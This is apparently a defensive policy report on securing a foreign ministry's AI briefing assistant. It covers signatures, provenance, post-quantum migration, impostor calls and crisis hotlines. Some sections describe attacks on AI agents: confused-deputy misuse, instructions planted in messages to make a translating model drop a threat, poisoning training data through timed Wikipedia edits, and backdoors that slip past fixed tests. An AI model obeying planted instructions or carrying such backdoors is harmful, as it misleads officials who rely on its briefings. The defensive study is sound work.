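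After a key is stolen, the ministry has to make every machine reject it. If the machines fetch the list of cancelled keys once a week, they keep accepting forgeries for three and a half days on average. Fetching it hourly cuts the average to half an hour.

The register needs the strongest protection, because it determines which other keys count. The ministry could give one key each to its security officer, its head of IT and an auditor, and let any two of them approve a change. Suppose each key has a 1 per cent chance of theft in a year, independently of the others. A thief needs at least two, and the chance of that is

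3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

The first term covers the three ways to steal exactly two keys, and the second covers the theft of all three. The same formula gives the chance that the ministry cannot make a legitimate change. If each key is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, because its holder is travelling or a card has failed, at least two are unavailable about 0.7 per cent of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³).

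| Signatures required | Forgery (per cent) | Failure to sign (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1 | 5 |
| Any one of three | 3 | 0.01 |
| Both of two | 0.01 | 9.8 |
| Any two of three | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.0001 | 14.3 |

Only the two-of-three rule improves on a single key in both columns. But the figures depend heavily on the keys failing independently. If all three keys are on the same model of card, and there is a 0.2 per cent chance that someone finds a flaw exposing every card of that model, the chance of forgery rises to about 0.23 per cent, nearly eight times what it would be with independent keys. The ministry should buy the cards from different makers and keep them in different buildings.

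### Feeds that resist signing

Much of the data the assistant uses has no signature that the ministry can check. Civilian GPS signals have none, and cheap radio equipment can imitate them. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered authenticated navigation messages since 2025, which stops a forger from inventing the contents. An adversary can still record the real signals and rebroadcast them late. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the signal's travel time, and radio signals travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second. Delaying one satellite's signal by that long can move the calculated position by hundreds of metres, enough for an explosion to be recorded on the wrong side of the line.

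A fixed sensor doesn't need satellites to establish its position, because surveyors can measure the position once and the ministry can store it in the register. To check the satellite time, the sensor can compare it with its own quartz clock. Even a modest clock drifts by only seconds a day, so a sudden jump of five minutes means something is wrong.

A satellite company can sign each photograph it takes, but correcting the image for terrain, cropping it or compressing it changes the data, and the signature then fails. A ministry should buy signed originals, keep them and do its own cropping. To guard against a supplier that an adversary has bribed or hacked, it can buy a picture of the same place from a second company.

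The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for photographs and video that allows for editing. A camera that follows the standard attaches a signed statement, called a manifest, to each picture. The manifest contains a hash of the picture and can include the device, the time and any edits. An editing program adds a second manifest that lists its changes and refers to the first. A viewer can then trace the file's history back through each signer.

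The chain of provenance often breaks before a video reaches the viewer. Many social media and messaging services strip the metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file, when they compress an upload, and screenshots don't preserve it either. The ministry then receives a plain video, which is also what a forger would supply. Most real footage from a ceasefire line will probably arrive this way, from a phone via Telegram, so a missing manifest is no evidence of forgery. The standard allows publishers to add an invisible watermark or store a fingerprint of the picture, either of which software can use to find the lost manifest. This helps when a service strips the metadata carelessly, but somebody who removes it on purpose will try to defeat the watermark too.

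A valid manifest can also be misleading. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon Z6III would sign a picture it had not taken if the user loaded the picture through the multiple-exposure mode, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. Photographing an image on a screen is simpler and doesn't require a flaw in the camera.

Web pages are even weaker evidence. The encrypted connection authenticates the website's server while the assistant's software fetches the page, but the site doesn't sign the page, so the ministry can't later prove to a partner what it said. The software can at least sign its own record of the address, the time and the exact text it received. For important pages, it should also fetch a second copy through an unrelated network, because a site can show one version to visitors from government networks and another to everyone else.

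### Instruments that fail in different ways

A signature can't show that a sound came from a loudspeaker or that the counting program was corrupted, so the ministry has to compare instruments. A loudspeaker beside the sensor's microphone can imitate explosions, but it barely shakes the ground, so a seismometer would record almost nothing. The ministry can also compare when the sound reaches different microphones. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if explosions are 680 metres from the bridge's microphone and 4,080 metres from the next one along the line, the sound should arrive after about 2 and 12 seconds. A recording played at the bridge would be too faint for the second microphone to pick up, and an adversary with two loudspeakers would have to reproduce the ten-second gap.

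Suppose the microphone and the seismometer each raise a false alarm on 2 per cent of quiet nights, and each detect 90 per cent of real explosions. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm on the same quiet night only 0.04 per cent of the time, or one night in 2,500, compared with one in 50 for either instrument alone. But both instruments detect the same explosion only 81 per cent of the time, so the briefing still has to list what only one instrument detected.

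Jan and Perdue, writing for the think tank CEPA, imagine officials in Washington watching an AI system confirm a ceasefire violation from sensor data and video that an adversary may have faked. The conclusion is convincing because several streams support it. However many streams there are, the officials would need to find out whether one intruder could have reached all of them. For example, two instruments in one box may share a battery, a clock, a radio and a private key, in which case one intruder can make their readings agree.

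### Messages between AI agents

The ministry's assistant may use separate agents to search the document store, read reports and write the briefing. Partner governments may also run agents that send it material. Each agent needs its own identity and short-lived key, but a valid key shows only which agent sent a request. The agent is usually acting for somebody, so the recipient also needs to check what that person allowed it to do.

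A signed delegation lets a document store check that an agent's request stays within the authority it was given. Suppose an officer authorises a coordinating agent to obtain the past day's sensor reports, with the permission expiring at 06:45. The coordinating agent can pass part of that authority to a search agent, such as permission to read reports from the bridge, but cannot add to it. Software at the document store checks the chain of signatures back to the officer and refuses any request that exceeds the permission granted at any step. This limits what an outsider can gain by tricking the search agent into misusing its authority, known as a confused deputy attack.

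Summaries cause a harder problem because they lose the connection to the original signature. Suppose sensor 12 signs the message "three explosions, 02:40". A reading agent summarises it as "explosions near the bridge, one sensor, unconfirmed" and signs the summary. Another agent shortens that to "shelling near the bridge" and signs it too. The briefing agent then receives a valid signature from inside the ministry on a sentence that no sensor signed. If each summary keeps the word "unconfirmed" 90 per cent of the time, the word remains after four summaries only 66 per cent of the time.

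Agents can also make one source look like several, as copied news stories do. If three agents summarise the same report for a fourth, the fourth receives three signed accounts that all rely on that report. Jan and Perdue warn in a piece for CEPA that AI agents may treat such repetition as proof.

The ministry can reduce both problems by requiring every statement to include the hashes of the items that support it. Ordinary software can then fetch the originals, verify their signatures and count three summaries of message 8,841 as one source. It should treat a statement without hashes as the agent's own inference. The software still can't tell whether a summary is faithful to its source, so a person or a separate model has to compare the two, at least for the claims that reach the minister.

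Signatures can make a planted instruction more credible. If one agent passes planted text to another as an instruction, as happened in the tests of CaMeL, the message carries the first agent's valid signature. Agents that sign their messages therefore still need separate channels for instructions and outside data.

### Old keys and quantum-resistant signatures

RSA is safe only while nobody can find the primes behind a public key, and the record for the largest RSA number factored was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, according to *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with the help of Anthropic's Claude (*RSA-896*, Weis, 2026). According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis's work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs running at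 once.

Many older devices use 1,024-bit keys. By the usual formula for the best general factoring method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. That would be around 900 GPU-years, or a month on 11,000 GPUs, which is within reach of a large state or technology company. The formula ignores memory, so the actual requirement could be higher. But attacks also now take less work. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) describes a method, also from September, for forging RSA signatures without factoring the key. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents found ways to forge 1,024-bit signatures and factor 1,024-bit keys with less work. Keys of 2,048 bits remained out of reach. By the same formula, they take tens of billions of times as much work as the September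 record.

The ministry should replace every 1,024-bit key now and stop relying on old signatures made with them. Somebody who breaks a retired key can write a cable today, date it 2012 and give it a valid signature. If the ministry enters hashes of its archived cables in a tamper-evident log before anyone breaks a key, it can later show which cables already existed.

Longer RSA keys only delay the problem, because a large enough quantum computer could break them. It could also break elliptic-curve signatures, which are shorter and very widely used. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. NIST's main standards for it are ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key establishment, in which two machines agree on a secret key for encryption. Governments prioritized encryption over signatures because spies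 can record messages now and decrypt them years later, whereas a forged signature has to fool someone when they check it.

That order of priority weakened in December 2026. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying this cryptography while testing unreleased models. They withheld the details but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

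Specialists disagree about which algorithms are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and concluded that post-quantum authentication had become urgent too. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replied that the NSA's earlier guidance already favoured the same larger keys, so the wording proves little. The companies' later statement establishes that weaknesses exist but does not identify which algorithms have them. Both specialists recommend moving faster, so their disagreement matters mainly for stopgaps. The NSA's guidance suggests that 3,072-bit RSA may be adequate for systems that cannot yet change, and Valsorda thinks it might be. However, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything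 using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

The new standards, ML-DSA and ML-KEM, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concluded that using the algorithm against the standards would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards. CIRG nevertheless advised using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. For example, if the ministry accepts only messages with valid RSA and ML-DSA signatures, a forger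 has to break both schemes.

The US deadlines come from three sets of rules. New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from January, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). An executive order of June 2026 covers other important federal systems, as the law firm Wiley explains in *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. NIST's timetable, described in EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), covers everyone required to follow NIST standards.

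| Systems | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases use quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| Other federal high-value and high-impact systems | Post-quantum key establishment | By 31 December 2030 |
| Other federal high-value and high-impact systems | Post-quantum signatures | By 31 December 2031 |
| All systems under NIST standards | No RSA or elliptic-curve public-key cryptography | After 2035 |

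Federal auditors found in October that agencies were behind in moving to post-quantum encryption, according to Geller (2026) in *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*. Products are behind too. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, reports that suppliers are already shipping post-quantum key exchange but that signatures lag.

One reason is the size of the signatures. A common elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, and an ML-DSA signature at the highest security level takes up 4,627. On a slow radio link of 1,200 bits a second, the elliptic-curve signature takes less than half a second to send and the ML-DSA signature takes about 31 seconds. Sensor 12 could sign only its reports of explosions and protect its routine messages with a 16-byte code made from a secret key it shares with the ministry. Quantum computers are little threat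 to such codes, but a code can't prove to a partner government that the message came from the sensor, because the ministry has the same key and could have made the code itself.

The ministry should also buy only sensors whose keys and signing method engineers can replace. Otherwise, a sensor installed in 2027 and built to last ten years would still be using the old signatures in 2037, two years after NIST's cut-off.

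## Confirming who is speaking, from phone calls to crisis lines between governments

Phone calls rarely carry the kind of digital signature that a sensor can attach to every report it sends. Suppose the partner government's ambassador rings the minister's adviser at 06:50, ten minutes before the minister has to speak, and says that the northern side has privately admitted shelling the bridge. The adviser recognises the voice, but a stranger using a clone of it would sound the same.

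### The false Rubio and later impostors

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025) reported that the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails in an AI-generated imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice. One target got a text message inviting them to talk on Signal, according to The Week's *AI scammer fakes Rubio messages to top officials*. On 3 July the State Department cabled a warning to all US embassies and consulates. One official told Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, that the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated".

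The department has not explained how it discovered the impostor. ASIS International notes that the display name was not a working email address, which gave the targets at least one clue. Signal users can choose any display name.

The approach fits a pattern that the FBI traces to at least 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who send a text message, chat briefly about something the target knows well, and almost immediately ask to move to an encrypted app. There they may ask about trade or security policy, or ask for money, a copy of a passport, an introduction to a colleague, or a code that gives them the target's contact list.

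Some of the 2026 cases were about money. A fake prime minister of Singapore on a Zoom call helped cheat a man out of US$3.8 million, according to Beltran's *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (2026). Mexican police arrested a former state treasurer on suspicion of using cloned voices to extort judges, governors and presidential staff, according to Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026).

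Other impostors have sought information about policy. Two Russian callers known as Vovan and Lexus posed as Rustem Umerov, then the secretary of Ukraine's security council, and reached presidential advisers in Lithuania and Estonia. The Lithuanian adviser, Deividas Matulionis, knew Umerov personally and was "almost certain" that the voice was real, according to razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It* (2026). Matulionis told the caller about plans to strengthen Lithuania's air defences but says that no secrets came up. Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* (2026) reports that Lithuanian officials checked with Ukraine only after the conversation.

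The callers also fooled Thanos Dokos, Greece's national security adviser, who likewise went to the intelligence service after the call (Lykavitos.gr's *Ντόκος για τη ρωσική παγίδα*, 2026). Enikos's *Θάνος Ντόκος* (2026) describes the use of audio and video deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of a real person, but the callers told HuffPost Greece that they had used only make-up.

A video that appeared in November shows three OpenAI national security staff talking for 17 minutes to the same false Umerov, who never showed his face. The callers say a real Ukrainian official in San Francisco, whom they had also fooled, spent weeks arranging the meeting, according to 凤凰网's *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能* (2026). If so, even an introduction from a genuine official did not confirm who was calling.

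The same pair reached Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, on the night in November 2022 when a missile landed in a Polish village. Duda spent seven and a half minutes assuring a caller posing as Emmanuel Macron that Poland did not want a war with Russia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Playing Telephone* (2022) attributes such calls to weak screening. One such call, to Britain's defence secretary, began with an email from a supposed Ukrainian embassy aide, which one department forwarded to another. The institute also suspects that leaders overestimate how well they know each other, and so might not notice a slightly different voice.

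### Why encryption does not identify the sender

Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices at the two ends can read a message. The app can verify which account's keys a message came from, but not who is holding the phone. When the Rubio impersonator left a voicemail, the encryption protected the recording from eavesdroppers but could not show that the speaker wasn't Rubio.

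An intruder can also take over a genuine account. In a campaign by Russian intelligence, officials get a message about suspicious activity that claims to be from "Signal Support". The FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) describes two ways the attackers then get in. If the target follows a link that connects the attackers' device to the account, both the target and the attackers can read and send messages. If the target hands over a verification code and PIN, the target loses the account. The attackers got into thousands of accounts this way without breaking any encryption.

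By June the attackers were also asking for the recovery key that unlocks a user's backed-up messages. A stolen key keeps working even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, according to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). The victim has to generate a new key, but that does not protect a backup the attackers have already downloaded.

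German media reported that the victims included two government ministers and the president of the Bundestag, Julia Klöckner. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that a former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service was also deceived. In January the attackers' database held more than 13,700 phone numbers, according to *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026). The FBI seized 26 web addresses linked to the campaign in June, but a related wave of phishing reached Germany in the autumn. *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (Hock, 2026) describes messages sent in the name of a German journalist, asking colleagues to discuss the choice of European negotiators for the Ukraine talks. The link appeared to lead to a video meeting but would have given the attackers access to the recipient's Telegram account.

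The usual advice to distrust strangers doesn't help when a message appears to come from someone the target knows. In October intruders took over the mailbox of a local manager of Germany's governing CDU party and emailed 6,500 people, including Chancellor Friedrich Merz (n-tv's *Hacker kapern CDU-Konto und schicken Phishing-Mail an Merz*, 2026). A reply asking whether the email was genuine would have gone to the intruders.

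Signal has promised an extra warning before users accept an unknown contact, which would help against a new account in Rubio's name but not against a friend's stolen account. Two users can also compare a safety number, a code derived from both accounts' keys. It changes when somebody registers the account on a new phone, but not when they link a second device. Spyware gets around these protections by reading messages on the phone after the app has decrypted them. In November Germany's digital minister confirmed that spyware had infected government members' devices, according to ZDFheute's *Hackerangriff mit Spyware* (2026).

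### Calling back

The ministry therefore needs a check that works even if the voice, the account and the number on the screen are all false. When the ambassador rings at 06:50, the procedure could be:

1. The adviser says that the rules require a call back, and hangs up.
2. The adviser dials the embassy's number from the ministry's own directory. If the call came through an app, the adviser uses an ordinary telephone line. A number that the caller offers, or that a web search finds, may belong to the impostor.
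3. The adviser asks the switchboard for the ambassador, and they exchange code words. Both hold the same printed list of numbered words. The adviser asks for word 17, and the ambassador gives it and asks for word 18. They then cross out both, because anyone who recorded the call now knows them.
4. A second ministry official rings a different person in the partner's capital and asks whether the government stands behind the message.
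5. Both officials log whom they called, on which number, and what they heard.

An impostor could defeat code words alone by calling the ambassador while on the line with the adviser, posing as the ministry, asking for word 17, and repeating the answer to the adviser. Calling back prevents this because the adviser reaches the embassy directly. If an intruder has diverted the embassy's line, the code words should expose the stranger who answers. The second official guards against a real ambassador who is mistaken, bribed or speaking under threat.

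The FBI recommends calling back on a number found independently and agreeing on a secret word with family members. A ministry can do better by collecting phone numbers and handing over lists of secret words in person, before it needs them. An impostor may start by announcing a new number, so staff should accept one only after confirming it through the old number.

Officials must never skip the check because of urgency or rank. Someone impersonating the president will put the most pressure on the minister, so the minister should have no power to make an exception. The ministry should also decide in advance what happens if time runs out. If nobody at the embassy has answered by 06:58, the minister should say that officials are examining reports of an attack, without blaming anyone.

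The rule will sometimes delay the response to a true warning. The ministry can reduce the harm by immediately allowing precautions that are easy to take and reverse. If an unverified caller warns that shelling is about to start, the peacekeepers can go to their shelters while officials make the calls. Accusing a government or moving troops towards the line has to wait for the answer.

The same procedure applies when software makes the contact. If a partner's AI agent phones to arrange a call or pass on a message, its voice is no evidence of whom it represents, so it should present a signed delegation from the official it acts for. The ministry's own assistant may look up the embassy's number and dial it, but it should not be able to edit the directory, because a planted email could cause it to replace the ambassador's number with a false one. A person should still hear the confirmation of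 anything the minister will act on.

### What a deepfake detector can add

Detectors look for traces that AI leaves in sound or pictures. They do much worse on real-world material than on the collections researchers usually test them with. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested them on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how reliably a detector ranks a fake above a genuine item, leading open-source detectors scored 50 per cent lower for video and 48 per cent lower for audio than in older tests. The best commercial products were right about 78 per cent of the time on video and 89 per cent on audio. Both fakes and detectors have changed since, so a buyer should ask for results on this year's fakes, over the phone lines and video software its staff use.

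Most of the alarms from even a fairly good detector would be false, because most calls are genuine. Suppose the ministry gets 2,000 calls a year from people who claim to be senior foreign officials, and four of them are impostors. A detector that catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine calls would flag about three impostors and 200 real officials. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be right, and staff would soon ignore them. It would also miss about one impostor a year, and the adviser might trust that caller more than if there were no detector.

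An adversary who can buy the same detector can adjust a clone until it passes. Detectors also can't catch impostors who use nothing synthetic. If the men who called Dokos did use make-up, their faces and voices were real, and so is the text in a message from a stolen account. The ministry can run extra checks when the detector raises an alarm, but it should never skip the call back because the detector found nothing.

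### The line between Washington and Moscow

Governments that distrust each other have long dealt with part of this problem by agreeing on a channel in advance. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to deliver, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It connected teleprinters, machines that print typed messages, rather than the red telephones shown in films.

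The two governments chose text because a leader speaking through an interpreter might mishear or answer too quickly. A written message gave the recipient time to consult advisers and left both sides with the same record. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the messages. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock so that they could find faults before a crisis. Each government supplied the encryption tapes for its own messages through its embassy in the other's capital. The tapes were random and used only once, so neither side had to reveal its more secret encryption methods.

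### Four ways a crisis line can fail

*Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes four scenarios for current crisis lines between nuclear-armed states and remedies for each.

| What goes wrong | Example | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides share no rules for using the line | US and Russian forces in Syria | Voluntary standards, including round-the-clock answering | Slow, because rivals distrust each other |
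| One side uses the line for threats or delay | China's conditions for talks on nuclear risk | The same standards, plus routine exchanges and notice of missile tests | May expose military activity |
| An impostor imitates a leader | A fake video of Kyiv's mayor | Biometric checks on the sender | Privacy, politics and incompatible equipment |
| An attack disables the equipment | Cyber sabotage, or an electromagnetic pulse that burns out circuits | A hardened network with many routes | Cost, and rivals may see it as escalation |

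The Syrian line worked well at first, according to Steins, but Russian officers then began to use it for vague threats. Before one attack, they warned US forces to leave a position, and the Americans replied that they were staying. Although each side knew who was at the other end and the words arrived intact, the Russians misread the reply and attacked anyway, suffering dozens of casualties.

Biometric checks are the weakest of the remedies. Steins proposes that each device scan the sender's voice, fingerprint, eye or face before it transmits. The report itself rates voiceprints only medium for security and high for risk of misuse, and cloned voices make them a poor choice. Iris scans do better, but a leader cannot replace one that leaks. A device could check the scan internally and send only a signature, so that no rival holds the biometric data, though the recipient would then have to trust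 the sender's device. For a written message, the recipient mainly needs to know that the other government authorized it. A signing key that only two officers together can use can establish this without scanning the leader.

### CATALINK

The institute had already proposed a hardened network, CATALINK. Each government would have a simple, rugged terminal with its own power supply for sending short encrypted text messages. The terminals would connect by satellite or various radio frequencies through a mesh, a network in which every relay can pass a message to several others. A message could still arrive if an attack destroyed most of the routes. The designs would be open so that each member's engineers could inspect them. Steins describes a similar network that would work without GPS or the internet and would back up existing hotlines rather than replace them.

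Two governments could start alone, but the full benefit requires all nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Many of the 36 pairs among them have no dependable direct line. Some of these states would be hard to bring in. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and the United States has no diplomatic relations with North Korea. Countries without nuclear weapons might also have to host relays.

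The objections are serious. Intelligence agencies will suspect that a rival has hidden something in the shared equipment, and open designs would only partly ease that suspicion, because it is very difficult to check that a finished chip matches its design. A network built to survive nuclear explosions might look like preparation for fighting a nuclear war, and it would be expensive to maintain for an event that may never come. One stolen terminal could also send false messages to eight governments instead of one.

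CATALINK would be most useful when both leaders want to talk but an attack has cut their lines. The recent failures of crisis lines had other causes. Such an attack is rare but extremely dangerous, so a small network between two or three willing states seems worth building.

### When the other side does not answer

Cryptography cannot make the other government answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Two months later, North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls. A terminal can return a signed receipt proving that a message arrived, so the sender knows that the silence is probably deliberate and not the result of a broken cable.

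A government may stay silent because answering could look like accepting blame, because the officer on duty has no authority to speak, or because its leaders think uncertainty helps them. China has argued that better communication should come after security conditions improve, which Steins criticises as a way to stall. Waiting would also leave the two sides without a crisis line in the years when they most need one.

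Daily exchanges help a little, because a sudden stop is a warning and officers who talk every day may find it easier to answer in a crisis. A third country can also carry messages. In January 2020, after a US strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Washington and Tehran communicated through the Swiss embassy. The foreign ministry should choose an intermediary in advance and decide how long to wait for the northern side to reply before turning to that intermediary.

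A government may also prefer not to find out whether a message is genuine. On 1 December 2026 an anonymous blog published, in Japanese and faulty English, a supposed transcript of a call between Macron and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. In it, the two agreed that Ukraine must fight on until 2029. Within about three days Russia had summoned both countries' ambassadors, and its foreign minister claimed "every reason" to believe the text (YAC News' *Russia summons British and French envoys over call transcript*, 2026). The British and French governments say the call never took place, and Britain's foreign secretary called the claim "transparent nonsense" (Al-Monitor's *UK top diplomat slams 'desperate' Russia tactics over Burnham-Macron call 'nonsense'*, 2026).

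Russia could have asked either embassy before its state media ran the story, but calling back to check doesn't help when the recipient gains from believing the forgery. Burnham's office could show everyone else Britain's published accounts of the prime minister's calls, which included none for that date. Those accounts cannot rule out an unrecorded call, but they give other governments a reason to doubt the transcript.

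### Messages that AI translates, summarises or drafts

AI can translate a crisis message in seconds, which removes one of the delays of 1962. It also puts a model between two leaders when a small error matters most. Suppose the north writes, "We will pull our guns back from the bridge by midnight unless southern patrols continue." A summary that reads "North to withdraw guns by midnight" drops the condition. If the patrols continue and the guns stay, the minister will think the north has broken a promise.

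Translation raises the same problem with single words. The Russian word *должны* can mean that the guns must leave by midnight or that somebody expects them to, and a fluent English sentence doesn't show that the model had to choose between these meanings. Comparing translations from two different models will reveal some of these choices, but both models may make the same wrong choice.

The original text and the sender's signature should therefore appear on the same screen as every translation and summary. The signature covers only the original, so without the original the minister has no authenticated text to consult. A human translator should check the parts that define obligations, such as dates, places, conditions, and words like "will", "may" and "unless". There might be 30 such words on a page, which a translator on call can check in a few minutes.

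A crisis message with a valid signature can still contain a planted instruction, such as one to leave a threat out of the translation. The model that translates the message should therefore have no tools and no access to other files.

Diplomats read a rival's wording closely because a new phrase may signal a change of policy. But if an AI model drafted the message, a new phrase may signal nothing. Both sides could agree to state when AI drafted a message, and a named official should approve every word before it goes out. For the most dangerous moments, they can avoid drafting altogether by using preset codes for fixed messages such as "No launch detected", as Steins suggests. Human translators from both sides can settle the wording of each message in advance, in both languages, so that no model has to interpret it during a crisis.

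## Detecting manipulation and working without the system

Suppose the assistant's briefings contain 30 mistakes in one month about who fired first, and 22 of them favour the northern side. Someone may have tampered with the system, the model may be bad at this kind of report, the supplier may have updated it, or the fighting may have changed in a way the model handles poorly. The ministry must work out which explanation is most likely, sometimes within minutes, before it decides whether to keep using the briefings.

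### Telling manipulation from ordinary faults

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95 per cent of 169 AI failures made public between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Brennen works for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The share is probably lower for a foreign ministry today because it has determined adversaries, and the count could not include manipulation that nobody noticed. Still, ordinary error is the sensible starting assumption when a system fails.

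The pattern of the mistakes can help distinguish manipulation from other causes. If each of the 30 mistakes were equally likely to favour either side, 22 or more would favour the north less than 1 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the bias could still be innocent, since the assistant may have drawn mostly on northern-language sources. A supplier's update usually causes a sudden change across many subjects on the day the version changes, which the ministry can look up in its logs. If the fighting itself has changed, observers and sensors will detect this independently of the assistant. Manipulation becomes more likely when the mistakes help one party, start without a new version, and involve a few documents or a politically important date. However, a careful adversary could wait for an update and make its changes the same day.

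The ministry also needs to monitor what happens inside the system. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) explains that an operator who monitors only inputs and outputs can't easily tell whether a problem comes from a contaminated document, a fault in an outside service or something the model made up (a hallucination).

Published research is little help in establishing the assistant's normal error rate. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 papers and other records dating from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 that evaluated AI on foreign policy. Five dealt with real-world matters, such as bias in territorial disputes or the risk that a model would escalate a crisis. The other seven used games, mainly the board game *Diplomacy*.

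The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some work, and governments may have their own classified tests. Pozniak and Sania also explain why such tests are hard to build. States hide their intentions and misrepresent their actions, so there may be no agreed right answer to score against. They recommend testing small, defined tasks instead of "foreign policy" as a whole. For example, if the task is monitoring compliance with an agreement, a tester can check whether the system identifies its sources, stays consistent over time, and refers conflicting reports to a person. The ministry could test its ceasefire assistant this way, and should start before it suspects manipulation.

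### What each check misses

The simplest check is a fixed set of questions that the assistant answers every morning. Suppose the ministry uses 200 old reports with agreed answers, and the assistant normally gets about 8 wrong, with a standard deviation of just under 3. A morning with 17 wrong answers would strongly suggest that the model or its instructions had changed. As with acceptance tests, the questions will probably miss a backdoor, because few of them, if any, will contain its trigger. The test also can't detect false documents in the store, because it doesn't use them. If the score stays steady while the briefings get worse, the cause is more likely to be the documents or a change in the fighting. The ministry should keep the questions secret, because an adversary who knew them could make sure the assistant still answered them correctly.

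The ministry can plant false records in the document store that no honest employee has any reason to open or edit. An alert when somebody opens or edits one may reveal an intruder, but an intruder who edits only the report about the bridge will not trigger it. The software must keep the false records out of the briefing.

Another check is to give the same documents to a clean copy of the model on a separate machine. Wording varies between runs, so the software should run each copy several times and compare the facts they extract, such as the date, the place and the accused side. If the live assistant repeatedly lists the south as the accused side and the clean copy lists the north, someone has probably altered the live model or its instructions. This check won't detect a false document or a backdoor that was in the model when the supplier delivered it, because the two copies will agree.

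A second model from another supplier is less likely to have the same backdoor. But two sound models will sometimes disagree, and both will repeat a lie in a document they both read. They may also have learned the same lie in training. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes research on how this could happen. Wikipedia makes snapshots of its pages on a predictable schedule, and many developers train models on them. An attacker who edits a page just before a snapshot gets the text into the training data even if volunteers remove it an hour later. The researchers estimated that attackers could poison at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They also found that an attacker could spend about $60 on expired web addresses and control 0.01 per cent of a large image dataset.

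If both suppliers trained their models on the same data snapshot, agreement between the models adds little evidence. A partner government's assistant may likewise confirm the ministry's briefing only because both governments bought the same model.

Software can also monitor which sources the assistant cites and which tools its agents use. The ministry first has to record what is normal, as CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) advise. The software might then raise an alert when a week-old website supplies a tenth of the day's citations, or when the summarising agent requests a type of file it has never opened. Before treating an alert as an intrusion, staff should rule out authorised work, such as an administrator installing an update. This monitoring misses a lie in a trusted newspaper, and it may miss an intruder who has a real password and uses the system's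 ordinary tools.

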